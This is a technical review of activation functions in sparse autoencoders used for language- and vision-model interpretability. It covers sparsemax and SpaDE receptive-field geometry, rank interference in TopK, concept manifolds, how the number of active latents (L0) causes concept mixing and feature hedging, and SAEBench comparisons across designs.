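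The researchers attribute the first failure to absorption, but it looks more like a case of ordinary polysemanticity. The second case matters for the claim that sparsemax adjusts the number of active latents to the complexity of the input. If three active latents can represent roughly one concept and miss another, an average of 24 active latents does not mean that 24 concepts are represented.

### Weak baselines and missing tests

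Wang and colleagues trained the ReLU autoencoder on CLIP with a penalty weight of 0.001, which is 12.5 times the 0.00008 that Lim and colleagues used. This contradicts their statement that they used the settings suggested in each baseline's own paper. The lower weight gave Lim and colleagues an average L0 of 149 on the same layer. On a larger CLIP model, they found that a tenfold increase in the weight cut L0 from 29 to 6 and more than doubled the squared error. The ReLU baseline may therefore have been much too sparse, although the 92.8% zeros reported in the supplement would imply the opposite.

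All the autoencoders also shared one learning rate, 0.0003, which could easily suit one design better than another. When Zaigrajew and colleagues tried five rates for each design on CLIP, they settled on 0.00005 for ReLU and 0.0005 for TopK, a tenfold difference.

The Gated results on text clearly point to poor training, since the error grows sixfold as the dictionary gets larger. The BatchTopK baseline is doubtful too. It never has lower error than TopK on OpenWebText, but Bussmann and colleagues, whose setup the text experiments largely follow, found that it mostly did across the same four dictionary sizes. One difference is the batch size, which is 128 here and was 4,096 in their experiments. If both numbers count tokens, BatchTopK had far fewer inputs to share its latents among.

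Stronger baselines would probably narrow sparsemax's lead, but it is hard to say by how much. The large gaps on images with one to ten latents seem most likely to remain, since they appear on nearly every image set and partly persist at K = 24. The text results are much weaker evidence because of the unexplained jumps and the missing counts.

The text experiments don't test whether the latents match concepts. The SAEBench tests would do this and allow comparison with other published autoencoders. Both models are also small. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, whereas several of the other designs have results on models with billions.

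There is no known independent replication. Stępień and colleagues did not include sparsemax when they tested SoftSAE. Wang and colleagues have released their code, so counting the active latents on text would be an easy first step toward replication.

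## Which concepts each activation function can isolate

Hindupur and colleagues based SpaDE, the other sparsemax autoencoder, on a geometric argument about receptive fields. A latent's receptive field is the region of input space in which the latent is active. A latent is monosemantic only if this region covers the inputs that contain one concept and no others. The activation function limits the shapes the region can take, so it also limits which concepts a single latent can isolate, however long the autoencoder trains.

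### Activation functions as projections

Like ReLU and sparsemax, TopK is a projection. Its allowed set is every non-negative vector with at most K nonzero entries.

JumpReLU is not a single projection, but Hindupur and colleagues show that it combines two:

$$\text{JumpReLU}(s_i) = \text{ReLU}(s_i - \theta_i) + \theta_i\,H(s_i - \theta_i)$$

The step function $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.2, a score of 0.9 gives 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. After a shift of one half, $H$ is also a projection onto the set $\{0, 1\}$.

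Zhu and colleagues derive ReLU from an L1 penalty, and JumpReLU and TopK from other penalties in the same way. The receptive field, though, depends only on where the activation value is above zero.

### The shapes of receptive fields

Let $w_i$ be a latent's encoder direction or, in SpaDE, its prototype. The conditions for latent $i$ to be active are:

| | Latent $i$ is active if |
|---|---|
| ReLU | $w_i \cdot x + b_i > 0$ |
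| JumpReLU | $w_i \cdot x + b_i > \theta_i$ |
| TopK | $w_j \cdot x > w_i \cdot x$ for fewer than K other latents $j$ |
| SpaDE | $\sum_j \max\left(0,\ \|x-w_i\|^2 - \|x-w_j\|^2\right) < 1/\lambda$ |

For ReLU, the region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary (a straight line in two dimensions). JumpReLU's threshold moves the boundary but leaves it flat. The same is true of Gated autoencoders, and of BatchTopK once a fixed threshold replaces the batch selection. All these designs rely on a flat boundary being able to separate each concept from everything else.

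TopK ranks latent $i$ above latent $j$ when $(w_i - w_j) \cdot x > 0$, so the boundary between them passes through the origin. Doubling the input doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The receptive field is therefore a union of cones with their tips at the origin, or at $b_{\text{dec}}$ if the encoder subtracts it first. TopK thus assumes that concepts differ in angle and that each needs the same number of latents. Hindupur and colleagues leave out the encoder offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$. When these offsets are included, the boundaries need not meet at one point, so the input's length can also affect the ranking.

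SpaDE's condition for activating a latent adds up how much closer each nearer prototype is to the input than the latent's own prototype. The sum is zero for the nearest prototype, so its latent is always active. Other latents switch off as the input moves away from their prototypes and towards others. SpaDE therefore relies on concepts being separated by distance.

Each SpaDE region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Hindupur and colleagues describe the region as a union of convex pieces, but the union is also convex. Each difference of squared distances is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant, so the sum in the condition is a convex function, and the region where a convex function stays below a fixed value is convex. A single SpaDE latent can therefore fit a compact cluster but not a ring or a crescent. The region can also extend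 to infinity, because every input, however distant, has a nearest prototype.

The same reasoning applies to Wang and colleagues' attention autoencoder, but its scores have no offsets, so they are all equal at the origin and every latent is active there. Each receptive field is therefore a convex region that includes the origin, so a latent that is active on a strong example of a concept is also active on any weaker example in the same direction. SpaDE can separate strong and weak examples by their length, so the SpaDE results below don't apply to the attention autoencoder.

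*From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of a model that plays Othello, introduces CosineSpaDE, a variant that replaces distance with cosine similarity. Its scores depend only on the input's direction, so its receptive fields are cones.

### Tests on artificial clusters

Hindupur and colleagues tested ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE on data that breaks some of these assumptions. They began with six round clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. The clusters were spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin, with their centres alternately at distance 1 and distance 3 from it. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the rest. The inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones, so any half-plane that contains an inner cluster's centre also contains at least one outer cluster's centre.

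Each autoencoder had 128 latents, and the researchers varied the sparsity. ReLU and JumpReLU reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inner one, while SpaDE reached 1 on both. All four designs ended with similar squared errors, so the difference could not be detected from reconstruction error.

A latent that fires on all of an inner cluster and on two other clusters of the same size has an F1 of 0.5. A better-placed line would include only one other cluster, giving an F1 of about 0.67. So the trained autoencoders fell short of the best F1 their geometry allows.

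TopK did somewhat poorly on both kinds of cluster, although its best latent captured the outer one quite well. The clusters all differ in angle, so with a small K, cone-shaped receptive fields could have isolated every one. The shape of a receptive field determines which concepts a latent can isolate, but training may not find a latent that isolates them.

In this experiment, the latents activated for the inner clusters but also for other clusters. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) therefore overstates the limitation by claiming that a latent will never activate for a concept outside its geometric bounds.

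To test concepts of different dimension, the researchers then generated five clusters in a 128-dimensional space and trained autoencoders with 512 latents on them. The clusters spanned 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions but had the same total variance. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the cluster's dimension; the 6-dimensional cluster, for example, needed K = 8. ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE used more latents on the higher-dimensional clusters and explained at least 80% of the variance of nearly all of them across the settings tested. At one setting, the number of active latents in SpaDE almost equalled each cluster's dimension.

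The exact K at which TopK succeeds is less certain than this suggests. Each cluster varied equally in all its directions, so explaining 80% of the variance in the 126-dimensional cluster takes about 101 perpendicular directions. The researchers tried only powers of two for K, so they could not tell whether TopK needs a K of about 101 or 126, which both fall between 64 and 128. In real data, a few directions may hold most of a concept's variance, and a K well below the concept's dimension could then be enough. The researchers did not test BatchTopK, which can give different inputs different numbers of latents.

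### A small language model and an image model

For a more realistic test, Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer language model on sentences from an artificial grammar resembling English. The concepts were parts of speech, and the autoencoders had 256 latents. SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their best sparsity level varied by part of speech. The value of K that TopK needed to explain 95% of the variance also varied by part of speech.

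If anything, the tuning put SpaDE at a disadvantage. The researchers tried many settings for the other designs and reported the best results, but for SpaDE they reused the penalty strength that had worked on the artificial clusters.

The last experiment used DINOv2, an image model, on ten ImageNet classes with about 1,500 images each. The autoencoders had 200 latents, fewer than the 768 dimensions of the inputs. SpaDE had the highest F1 on every class and reached 1 on a few, including "tench" (a fish) and "gas pump". Some of its latents responded to parts of objects, such as a dog's ears, eyes and paws. In the other designs, latents often fired together across different classes, but in SpaDE only certain pairs did.

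### How far these results reach

Hindupur and colleagues list several limits of SpaDE and don't claim it is the best design for every purpose. The most important limit is that the concepts they tested were mutually exclusive, since each point belonged to one cluster and each word was one part of speech. In a language model, concepts such as "country" and "noun" occur together, so two latents that often fire together may be correct.

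SpaDE's latents can also become too specialised. In the two-dimensional test, SpaDE split one cluster into two subgroups. The F1 results come from only the few best latents for each concept, so they would not show this splitting if at least one latent still covered the whole concept.

The artificial data suited SpaDE unusually well. Its designers built it to handle two properties, curved boundaries and varying dimension, and then tested it on data with those properties. The clusters were also round, which is the ideal shape for a latent that responds near a prototype. They lay in a plane, where it is harder to separate clusters with flat boundaries. In five or more dimensions, a flat boundary can separate each of six small clusters from the others unless their centres happen to lie in a space of fewer than five dimensions.

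In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), including one of SpaDE's designers, tested SpaDE on overlapping concepts. They generated sentences and labeled each one for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained autoencoders on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B and measured how strongly the best latent for each concept correlated with its label.

SpaDE did not lead overall here. TopK was among the best of the ordinary autoencoders, although it did less well on positive sentiment. SpaDE's advantage was that its scores held steady when the researchers raised the correlation between two concepts to as much as 0.5. In all the designs, most latents responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents, and predicting a label as well as possible generally took about ten of them.

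### Combining several half-spaces

A concept that no single ReLU latent can isolate may still be easy to find from several. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, worked out when this is possible. Let $C$ be the set of inputs with a concept and $D$ the set of inputs without it. Write $\text{Conv}$ for the smallest convex region around a set, and a bar for a set together with its boundary points. One ReLU latent can separate $C$ from $D$ exactly when

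$$\text{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\text{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing$$

Several latents can do so together, with an input counting as a match only if all of them fire, exactly when

$$\text{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing$$

So one latent can isolate a concept if the convex hull of the inputs with the concept doesn't intersect the convex hull of the inputs without it. A group of latents can isolate the concept under a weaker condition, that no input without it lies inside the convex hull of the inputs with it. The inner clusters in the SpaDE experiment meet this weaker condition, apart from stray points. Three half-planes can intersect to form a triangle around one of these clusters, even though each half-plane also contains other clusters.

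Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight clusters in a plane, one of which was surrounded by others. These are the F1 scores for that cluster from the best of ten training runs:

| | One latent | Several latents |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, L0 = 9 | 0.405 | 0.887 (seven latents) |
| TopK, K = 7 | 0.441 | 0.958 (three latents) |

They also used real embeddings of images from the same ten ImageNet classes and of sentences from Yelp reviews with one to five stars. For 13 of these 15 concepts, the best ReLU score came from several latents. But for 12 of the 15, the best score overall came from a single TopK latent.

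A ReLU autoencoder can do badly at isolating a class even when a flat boundary separates it almost perfectly. In the activations of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, a linear classifier separated the image class tench from the other classes with an error of only about 0.001%, so a half-space that isolates tench exists. Yet the best combination of ReLU latents reached an F1 of only 0.87, while one TopK latent reached 0.98. Hindupur and colleagues had taken ReLU's uneven F1 scores on DINOv2 as a sign that some classes are harder to separate with a flat boundary. The tench result comes from a different image model, so it does not rule out their explanation, but low F1 alone is weak evidence for it.

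### Rank interference

A single TopK latent can isolate concepts so well because the other latents add boundaries to the region where it is active. Zhang and colleagues call this mechanism rank interference, in which a latent with a positive score stays off because other latents score higher.

They give an example with a one-dimensional input $x$, three latents and K = 2. The scores are 1, $x + 2$ and $2 - x$:

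| Input | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Latent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Active |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Inactive |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Active |

Latent 1's own score never changes, but the latent is active on both sides of a gap. Half-spaces and SpaDE regions are convex, so they can't have such a gap.

Rank interference helps when it turns a latent off on inputs without the concept, but it can also make the latent miss inputs that contain the concept. Both when a latent fires and what it means depend partly on the rest of the dictionary, not on its encoder direction alone.

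Zhang and colleagues found the harmful kind in 18 TopK autoencoders that the SAEBench team had trained on Gemma 2 2B. They used about 169,000 tokens and took each token's first letter as the concept. In one autoencoder with K = 40, the main latent for "starts with S" missed 682 test tokens that start with S. On 306 of those, a latent for fragments containing "st" carried the first-letter information instead, which is a case of absorption.

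At K = 20, the general latent's score was positive on 85% to 96% of the tokens where only a more specific latent fired. Latents picked at random had positive scores on only 2% to 12% of those tokens. The encoder had therefore detected the letter, and plain ReLU applied to the same scores would have let the general latent fire.

Raising K slightly would not have fixed this, because the general latent usually ranked far below the cutoff. With K at 80 or more, its median rank on these tokens was between 500 and 2,900. A ReLU autoencoder might not have avoided the problem either, since it would have learned different scores.

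### Directions, regions or curves

How much these shapes matter depends on how networks represent concepts. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has one direction, and an activation's position along it shows how strongly the concept is present. A half-space suits such a concept well if the directions of other concepts don't overlap too much with its direction.

Much of the evidence fits this view. Mueller and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each value of their four concepts. Each classifier was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others, so flat boundaries could isolate all of them. Zhang and colleagues used a linear classifier to read a token's first letter from Gemma 2 2B, and it was correct 95.8% of the time. These classifiers learn from labels, which sparse autoencoders don't have, but they show that suitable boundaries exist.

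Hu and colleagues also model activation vectors as sparse sums of directions. In their tests, BiJumpReLU explained at least 85.5% of the variance with such sums. But when they compared the directions with HowNet, a database in which experts break word meanings into basic units, only a few directions matched a whole unit. Most units corresponded to several directions from different layers. So even if directions are the right building blocks, a single direction may often represent only part of a human concept.

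Other concepts seem to need more than one dimension. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined ages, temperatures, colours, years and days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B. The activation vectors for each of these lay along smooth, low-dimensional curves or surfaces, called manifolds, on which nearby points had similar meanings. When the researchers gradually moved an activation vector from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples, the model's predictions also changed smoothly. This suggests that the model uses the positions in between.

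Good reconstruction can't settle the dispute, because many short straight pieces can approximate a curve. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways for an autoencoder to represent a manifold. It can use a small, fixed group of latents whose directions span the space containing the whole manifold, and whose activation values give the position on it. Or it can tile the manifold, with each latent covering one part.

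One study trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on 500 million tokens and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None of the designs represented the manifolds with compact groups of latents. Reconstructing a manifold well took far more latents than the manifold had dimensions, and many of those latents overlapped. In the manifold for calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others fired on years in a particular decade.

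The receptive fields had the shapes Hindupur and colleagues had derived. Around the representations of the days of the week, the ReLU autoencoder divided the space with straight cuts and TopK divided it by angle. This is good evidence that the geometry applies to a full-sized language model, although two of SpaDE's designers worked on the study, which did not include SpaDE.

ReLU can sometimes isolate concepts that lie on a curve. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Along Wednesday's direction, Wednesday is at 1, Tuesday and Thursday are at about 0.62, and the other days are lower. A ReLU latent with a cutoff of 0.8 therefore isolates Wednesday, and six more latents can isolate the other days. A half-space fails only when a concept lies among others, as the inner clusters do, or differs from another only by being weaker. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier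 work that found concepts distinguished by magnitude, but it is unclear how common these are in large language models.

Seven such latents do not show that the days of the week form a circle. To recover such structure, Bhalla and colleagues looked for groups of latents that fire together, or avoid firing together, more than their individual firing rates would predict. In a BatchTopK autoencoder, this grouped the latents for temperature, those for colours and those for political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracked how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Comparing the latents' dictionary directions did not recover the known groups, because latents that cover different parts of one curve can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping latents by their firing as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur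 the groups.

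## What happens when too few or too many latents are active

The number of active latents, L0, affects which directions the autoencoder learns, so a latent can respond to several things even when every concept is a simple direction. Most papers treat L0 as a free choice between a shorter list of latents and a better reconstruction. In *Sparse but Wrong* (ICML 2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value and that other values produce wrong latents.

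Their main evidence comes from artificial inputs, each a sum of perpendicular directions that stand for known concepts. The average number of concepts per input is the true L0. Most of their autoencoders used BatchTopK because it lets researchers set L0 directly, even to a value that isn't a whole number.

### Too few active latents

The smallest model has five concepts, each present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first concept tends to occur with each of the other four (a correlation of 0.4), which are independent of one another. With an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five directions exactly. The researchers then started another autoencoder at the correct directions and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four concepts each took on some of the first concept's direction, but none of one another's.

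An L0 of 1.8 forces the autoencoder to leave out one in ten of the concepts present. Suppose it leaves out the first concept on an input where the second concept's latent is active. If the correlation between the two concepts' on/off values is 0.4, the first concept is present in 64% of inputs that contain the second and 24% of inputs that don't. Adding a little of the first concept's direction to the second concept's latent therefore recovers some of what the autoencoder left out.

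When the correlation was negative, the four latents included a negative amount of the first concept. When there was no correlation, the latents did not mix the concepts. Negative correlations are common in language, so a latent for French poetry might include a meaningless negative amount of the "Harry Potter" concept.

An even smaller example shows how much lower the error can be with a wrong dictionary than with the correct one. Suppose two perpendicular concepts each have strength 1, and only one latent can be active at a time. The first concept appears alone in 40% of inputs, both appear in another 40%, and neither appears in the remaining 20%.

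| Dictionary | Error on the first concept alone | Error on both | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for each concept | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| First latent mixes the two concepts 60:40 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| One latent for the first concept, one for the pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare the first two dictionaries. The third does even better, but its latent for the pair doesn't show that two concepts are present.

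They also prove that when K is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, however many concepts there are. Adding a small amount ε of a left-out concept to an active latent reduces the error in proportion to ε, but increases the error on other inputs only in proportion to ε².

The proof assumes an autoencoder without offsets and predicts positive mixing even between uncorrelated concepts. The experiments showed no such mixing when concepts were uncorrelated, probably because the output offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ can supply the average amount of a missing concept. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, observed this in an autoencoder with one latent and two independent concepts. The latent learned the first concept, and the offset learned the second at a strength of 0.2, the share of inputs that contained it.

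### A wrong dictionary with a lower error

The larger model has 50 concepts in 100 dimensions, with a random mix of positive and negative correlations and a true L0 of 11. The autoencoder again learned every concept exactly when its L0 was also 11, but when its L0 was 5, every latent was wrong, and the latents for common concepts were the worst.

The autoencoder trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Training to minimise the error therefore leads away from the correct dictionary.

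This is a problem for the usual way of comparing designs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lowest curve. In the 50-concept model, the correct dictionary had a higher error than the trained one whenever L0 was below 11, so a training method that found the true concepts would look worse on such a plot. In the most extreme case, an L0 of 1, the trained latents had virtually no relation to the true concepts, according to *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a post on the same experiments.

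Many published comparisons of TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU use between 16 and 64 active latents, which may be well below the true L0 of a language model. The result means that reconstruction at a low L0 cannot show which design has the better dictionary. It does not reverse those comparisons, because a lower error is not a sign of worse latents either.

### Too many active latents

A high L0 causes a different problem, because many dictionaries can then reconstruct the inputs equally well. For example, a dictionary for two perpendicular concepts might have two latents, each with a direction equal to one concept minus a tenth of the other. It can still reconstruct either concept perfectly by activating one latent at about 1 and the other at about 0.1. If L0 is high enough to allow the second activation, this dictionary has the same reconstruction error as the correct one, so minimizing that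 error doesn't favor the correct directions.

In the 50-concept model, an autoencoder with an L0 of 18 still learned many concepts correctly. Too high an L0 did more damage in a model with 20 concepts and a true L0 of 5, described in *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, an earlier post by the same team. An L0 of 6 made some latents slightly wrong, and an L0 of 8 ruined most of them. Latents for rare concepts were damaged most, whereas too low an L0 mainly damaged those for common concepts.

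An L0 that starts too high is easier to correct than one that starts too low. In the 50-concept model, the researchers moved L0 steadily to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 training steps, then held it there for another 5,000. The autoencoder learned the correct concepts when L0 started at 20, but many latents were still wrong at the end of training when it started at 2. This is probably because mixed latents give a lower error when L0 is low, so training settles into a solution that is hard to leave.

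Makhzani and Frey lower K during training, and Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe starts with thousands of active latents. Both go from more active latents to fewer, which is the safer direction. They were meant to prevent dead latents, but they may also reduce mixing.

Training at two values of K can help when the true L0 is unknown. In the 20-concept model, the team trained on the sum of the errors at K = 4 and K = 8. Some mixing remained when the two errors had equal weight, but giving the K = 8 error 20 times the weight recovered all the concepts. Gao and colleagues' Multi-TopK also combines two values of K, but it gives the higher one only an eighth of the lower one's weight, so it may not have the same benefit.

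### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the mixing at low L0 a form of feature hedging. *Feature Hedging* introduced the term for a similar problem in dictionaries with too few latents overall. If a concept has no latent of its own, the autoencoder can reduce its error by adding part of that concept to the latents of correlated concepts.

Hedging differs from absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general concept:

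| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure to use fewer active latents | Pressure to reduce reconstruction error |
| Concepts affected | A general concept and a specific one, both with latents | Correlated concepts, at least one without a latent |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Usually worse | Usually better |

Simply changing the dictionary's size therefore tends to trade one problem for the other.

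Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continuing training. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new one's. They subtracted the shift expected along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell sharply as dictionaries grew from 128 to 65,536 latents but never disappeared.

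BatchTopK autoencoders showed more hedging than ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty. The penalty may make a latent less likely to take on a positively correlated concept, because the latent would then fire on more inputs.

L0 had only a minor effect compared with dictionary size. This seems to be evidence against a large role for L0, but the test may miss much of the mixing that a low L0 causes. Adding latents to the dictionary does not help when too few are active if K stays the same.

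### Detecting a wrong L0 from the dictionary

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain part of the same concept, their directions become more alike. The researchers therefore average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

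Here $M$ is the number of latents and $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. If the concepts are perpendicular and two latents both contain the same concept with a weight of 0.3, the cosine between those latents rises from 0 to 0.09. If one of the weights is negative, the cosine is −0.09, which counts the same because the formula discards the sign.

In the 50-concept model, this measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still roughly lowest there when the researchers represented the concepts in only 40 dimensions, which made their directions overlap.

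Using the measure normally requires training many autoencoders at different values of L0. The researchers also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, starting high and lowering it towards the value that minimises the measure. This worked very well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The measure responds slowly to changes in L0 and is nearly flat just above the correct value, so the search can easily go too low and do lasting damage.

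A low value also doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct. Random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.017. A language model's true concepts also may not be as close to perpendicular as possible, because overlap between related concepts can be useful, as Prieto and colleagues found.

### Results on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the measure on BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on 500 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They compared it with sparse probing on more than 100 tasks. This probing method is close to the one Chanin later found to be the most reliable concept measure in SAEBench.

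On Llama, the similarity had a clear minimum, as on artificial data. On layer 5 of Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a wide range above that. In both models, probing was best at an L0 of about 200, just above the point below which the similarity rose sharply. The researchers therefore recommend looking for this bend instead of the exact minimum. They consider the measure better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at finding the best one, and advise using it alongside probing where labelled data exist.

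The researchers looked at public autoencoders with a reported L0 on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring autoencoder latents, and most had an L0 below 100. If 200 is about right for these models, many people have been using autoencoders whose latents mix concepts. The researchers suspect this partly explains the disappointing results of steering, which adds a latent's direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A mixed latent could push the model towards a combination that never occurs in its training data, such as a token that stands for a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once.

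However, the best L0 for probing may not be the true L0. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision. A score that depends on both will often peak at an intermediate L0, even if no single number of active latents is correct. This explanation is less likely because the probing results agree with the similarity measure, but the two could agree for other reasons.

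### JumpReLU and BatchTopK at high L0

The researchers compared JumpReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders trained on a billion tokens from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At low L0, the two designs behaved alike and both did poorly at probing. At high L0, JumpReLU did much better at probing, and its directions became less similar to one another than BatchTopK's did.

This is probably because BatchTopK uses a single threshold for all latents. Latents for which it is too low fire too often, and those for which it is too high fire too rarely, so the same L0 is in effect too high for some latents and too low for others.

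The projections of inputs onto the dictionary directions fit this explanation. If latents mix many concepts, unrelated inputs should have sizeable positive and negative projections onto them. In BatchTopK autoencoders, the projections were widely spread at L0s of 10 and 2,000 and much closer to zero at 200. At 750, most were even closer to zero, but some formed a separate group with very large values. The researchers suspect that some latents had become cleaner while others had become more mixed.

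BatchTopK can partly compensate for its shared threshold by giving each latent a different encoder offset, and its offsets varied much more than JumpReLU's. But an offset also changes the activation values. If the shared threshold is 0.2 and a latent should switch on at 0.1, adding 0.1 to its score gives the right cutoff but makes all its activation values 0.1 too high. JumpReLU can lower the latent's threshold without changing these values, and its thresholds became more varied as L0 rose.

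Separate thresholds may be only part of the explanation. The JumpReLU autoencoders used Anthropic's recipe, which trains the thresholds together with the other parameters, whereas BatchTopK's threshold gets no gradient. Testing JumpReLU with one shared, trainable threshold would help separate the two effects. The comparison also covers only one layer of one model.

### Is there a single correct L0?

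Even on artificial data, the correct L0 depends on the size of the dictionary. When the autoencoder for the 50-concept model had only 25 latents, the best L0 was about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common concepts in an input. The synthetic benchmark has 16,384 concepts and a true L0 of 34, but an L0 of 25 suited most autoencoders with 4,096 latents. Language models may have many more concepts than any practical dictionary has latents, so an estimate of 200 applies to a dictionary of a given size, not to the model as a whole.

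It also isn't always clear what should count as one concept. If the days of the week lie on a circle, an autoencoder could represent each day with one active latent or with two that give its position. Both would be reasonable but would give different values of L0. *Sparse but Wrong* considers only concepts that are single directions.

A correct L0 is not enough to recover the concepts, either. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated inputs from 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions, with 20 concepts present on average. They then trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. These are the shares of concepts they recovered:

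| | Equally common concepts | Common and rare concepts |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

In the first test, BatchTopK learned a direction whose cosine similarity to the true one exceeded 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 concepts, although it explained about 67% of the variance. In the second test, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered mainly the most common concepts.

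Recovery was perfect in the 50-concept model, but this task is much harder. With 32 times as many concepts as dimensions, the directions overlap heavily. By a rough calculation, an encoder that used the true concept directions would still score dozens of absent concepts above a typical present one on a typical input. Korznikov and colleagues chose this ratio because real autoencoders often have at least 32 times as many latents as dimensions. But their concepts had random directions and occurred independently, whereas a trained network may arrange its concepts to reduce interference.

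Surprisingly, a TopK autoencoder can learn the right dictionary even though it uses the wrong number of latents on most inputs. When 3,200 independent concepts are equally likely to be present, only about 9% of inputs contain exactly 20. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeds because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

### What this means for learned counts

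These results suggest that a count of active latents learned from reconstruction error alone may be wrong. This is an inference, because neither *Sparse but Wrong* nor *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests a design that predicts K or uses sparsemax. If mixed latents can give a lower error than correct ones, we can't conclude from a low error that the count is right. Above the true L0, extra latents may still reduce the error slightly by fitting noise or interference.

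Stępień and colleagues still choose a target for the average number of latents active in SoftSAE, so the predictor mainly learns how to distribute a fixed total across inputs. If the target is too low, the predictor may simply learn where mixed latents reduce the error most.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the usual L0 values are too low, so Top-AFA's very high L0 could be right. However, Lee and colleagues did not check it against a known number of concepts.

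The inference applies most directly to Wang and colleagues' sparsemax attention autoencoder, which has no target L0 and is trained only on reconstruction error. It averages 24 active latents on ImageNet, which could be close to the true L0 for that dictionary, but the training method gives no particular reason to expect this.

A sparsity penalty can sometimes lead training to the right number of active latents. In the 50-concept model, JumpReLU's L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty weights, probably because almost all the concepts had strengths near 1 when present. Any threshold between the interference and those strengths would keep the same latents active. In a language model, concepts probably vary much more in strength, so there may be no such gap.

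Researchers could test the adaptive designs on the same artificial data by comparing the learned count with the true number of concepts on each input. They would also need to check the directions, because an autoencoder could get the count right and still mix concepts.

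## Comparisons across activation functions on shared benchmarks

Most papers on a new activation function train their own baselines with older functions, and a badly tuned baseline can make the new function look better than it is. It is fairer to train every design on the same data with the same settings. Several groups have done this, but none included a sparsemax autoencoder. Their results show whether the designs that reconstruct best also have latents that best match concepts.

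### The ranking in SAEBench

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. They compared seven designs: ReLU with an L1 penalty, p-annealing, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0 ranged from 20 to about 1,000. They trained every autoencoder on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

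On loss recovered, the order at an L0 below 100 was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, the first five were nearly level. The concept measures gave a different order. These are the results for the largest dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B:

| Measure | Best design at typical L0 | ReLU with an L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | BatchTopK | Last |
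| Absorption | Matryoshka | Last |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | Last |
| Spurious correlation removal | Matryoshka | Last |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Matryoshka | Last |
| Sparse probing, one latent | Matryoshka | Best of all above an L0 of 200 |

ReLU was last on reconstruction and on four of the five concept measures, so much worse reconstruction did go with worse latents. Among the newer designs, reconstruction predicted concept scores poorly. Matryoshka came fifth on loss recovered but first on all five concept measures, at least up to an L0 of about 200. Gated autoencoders recovered more of the loss than p-annealing but had more absorption.

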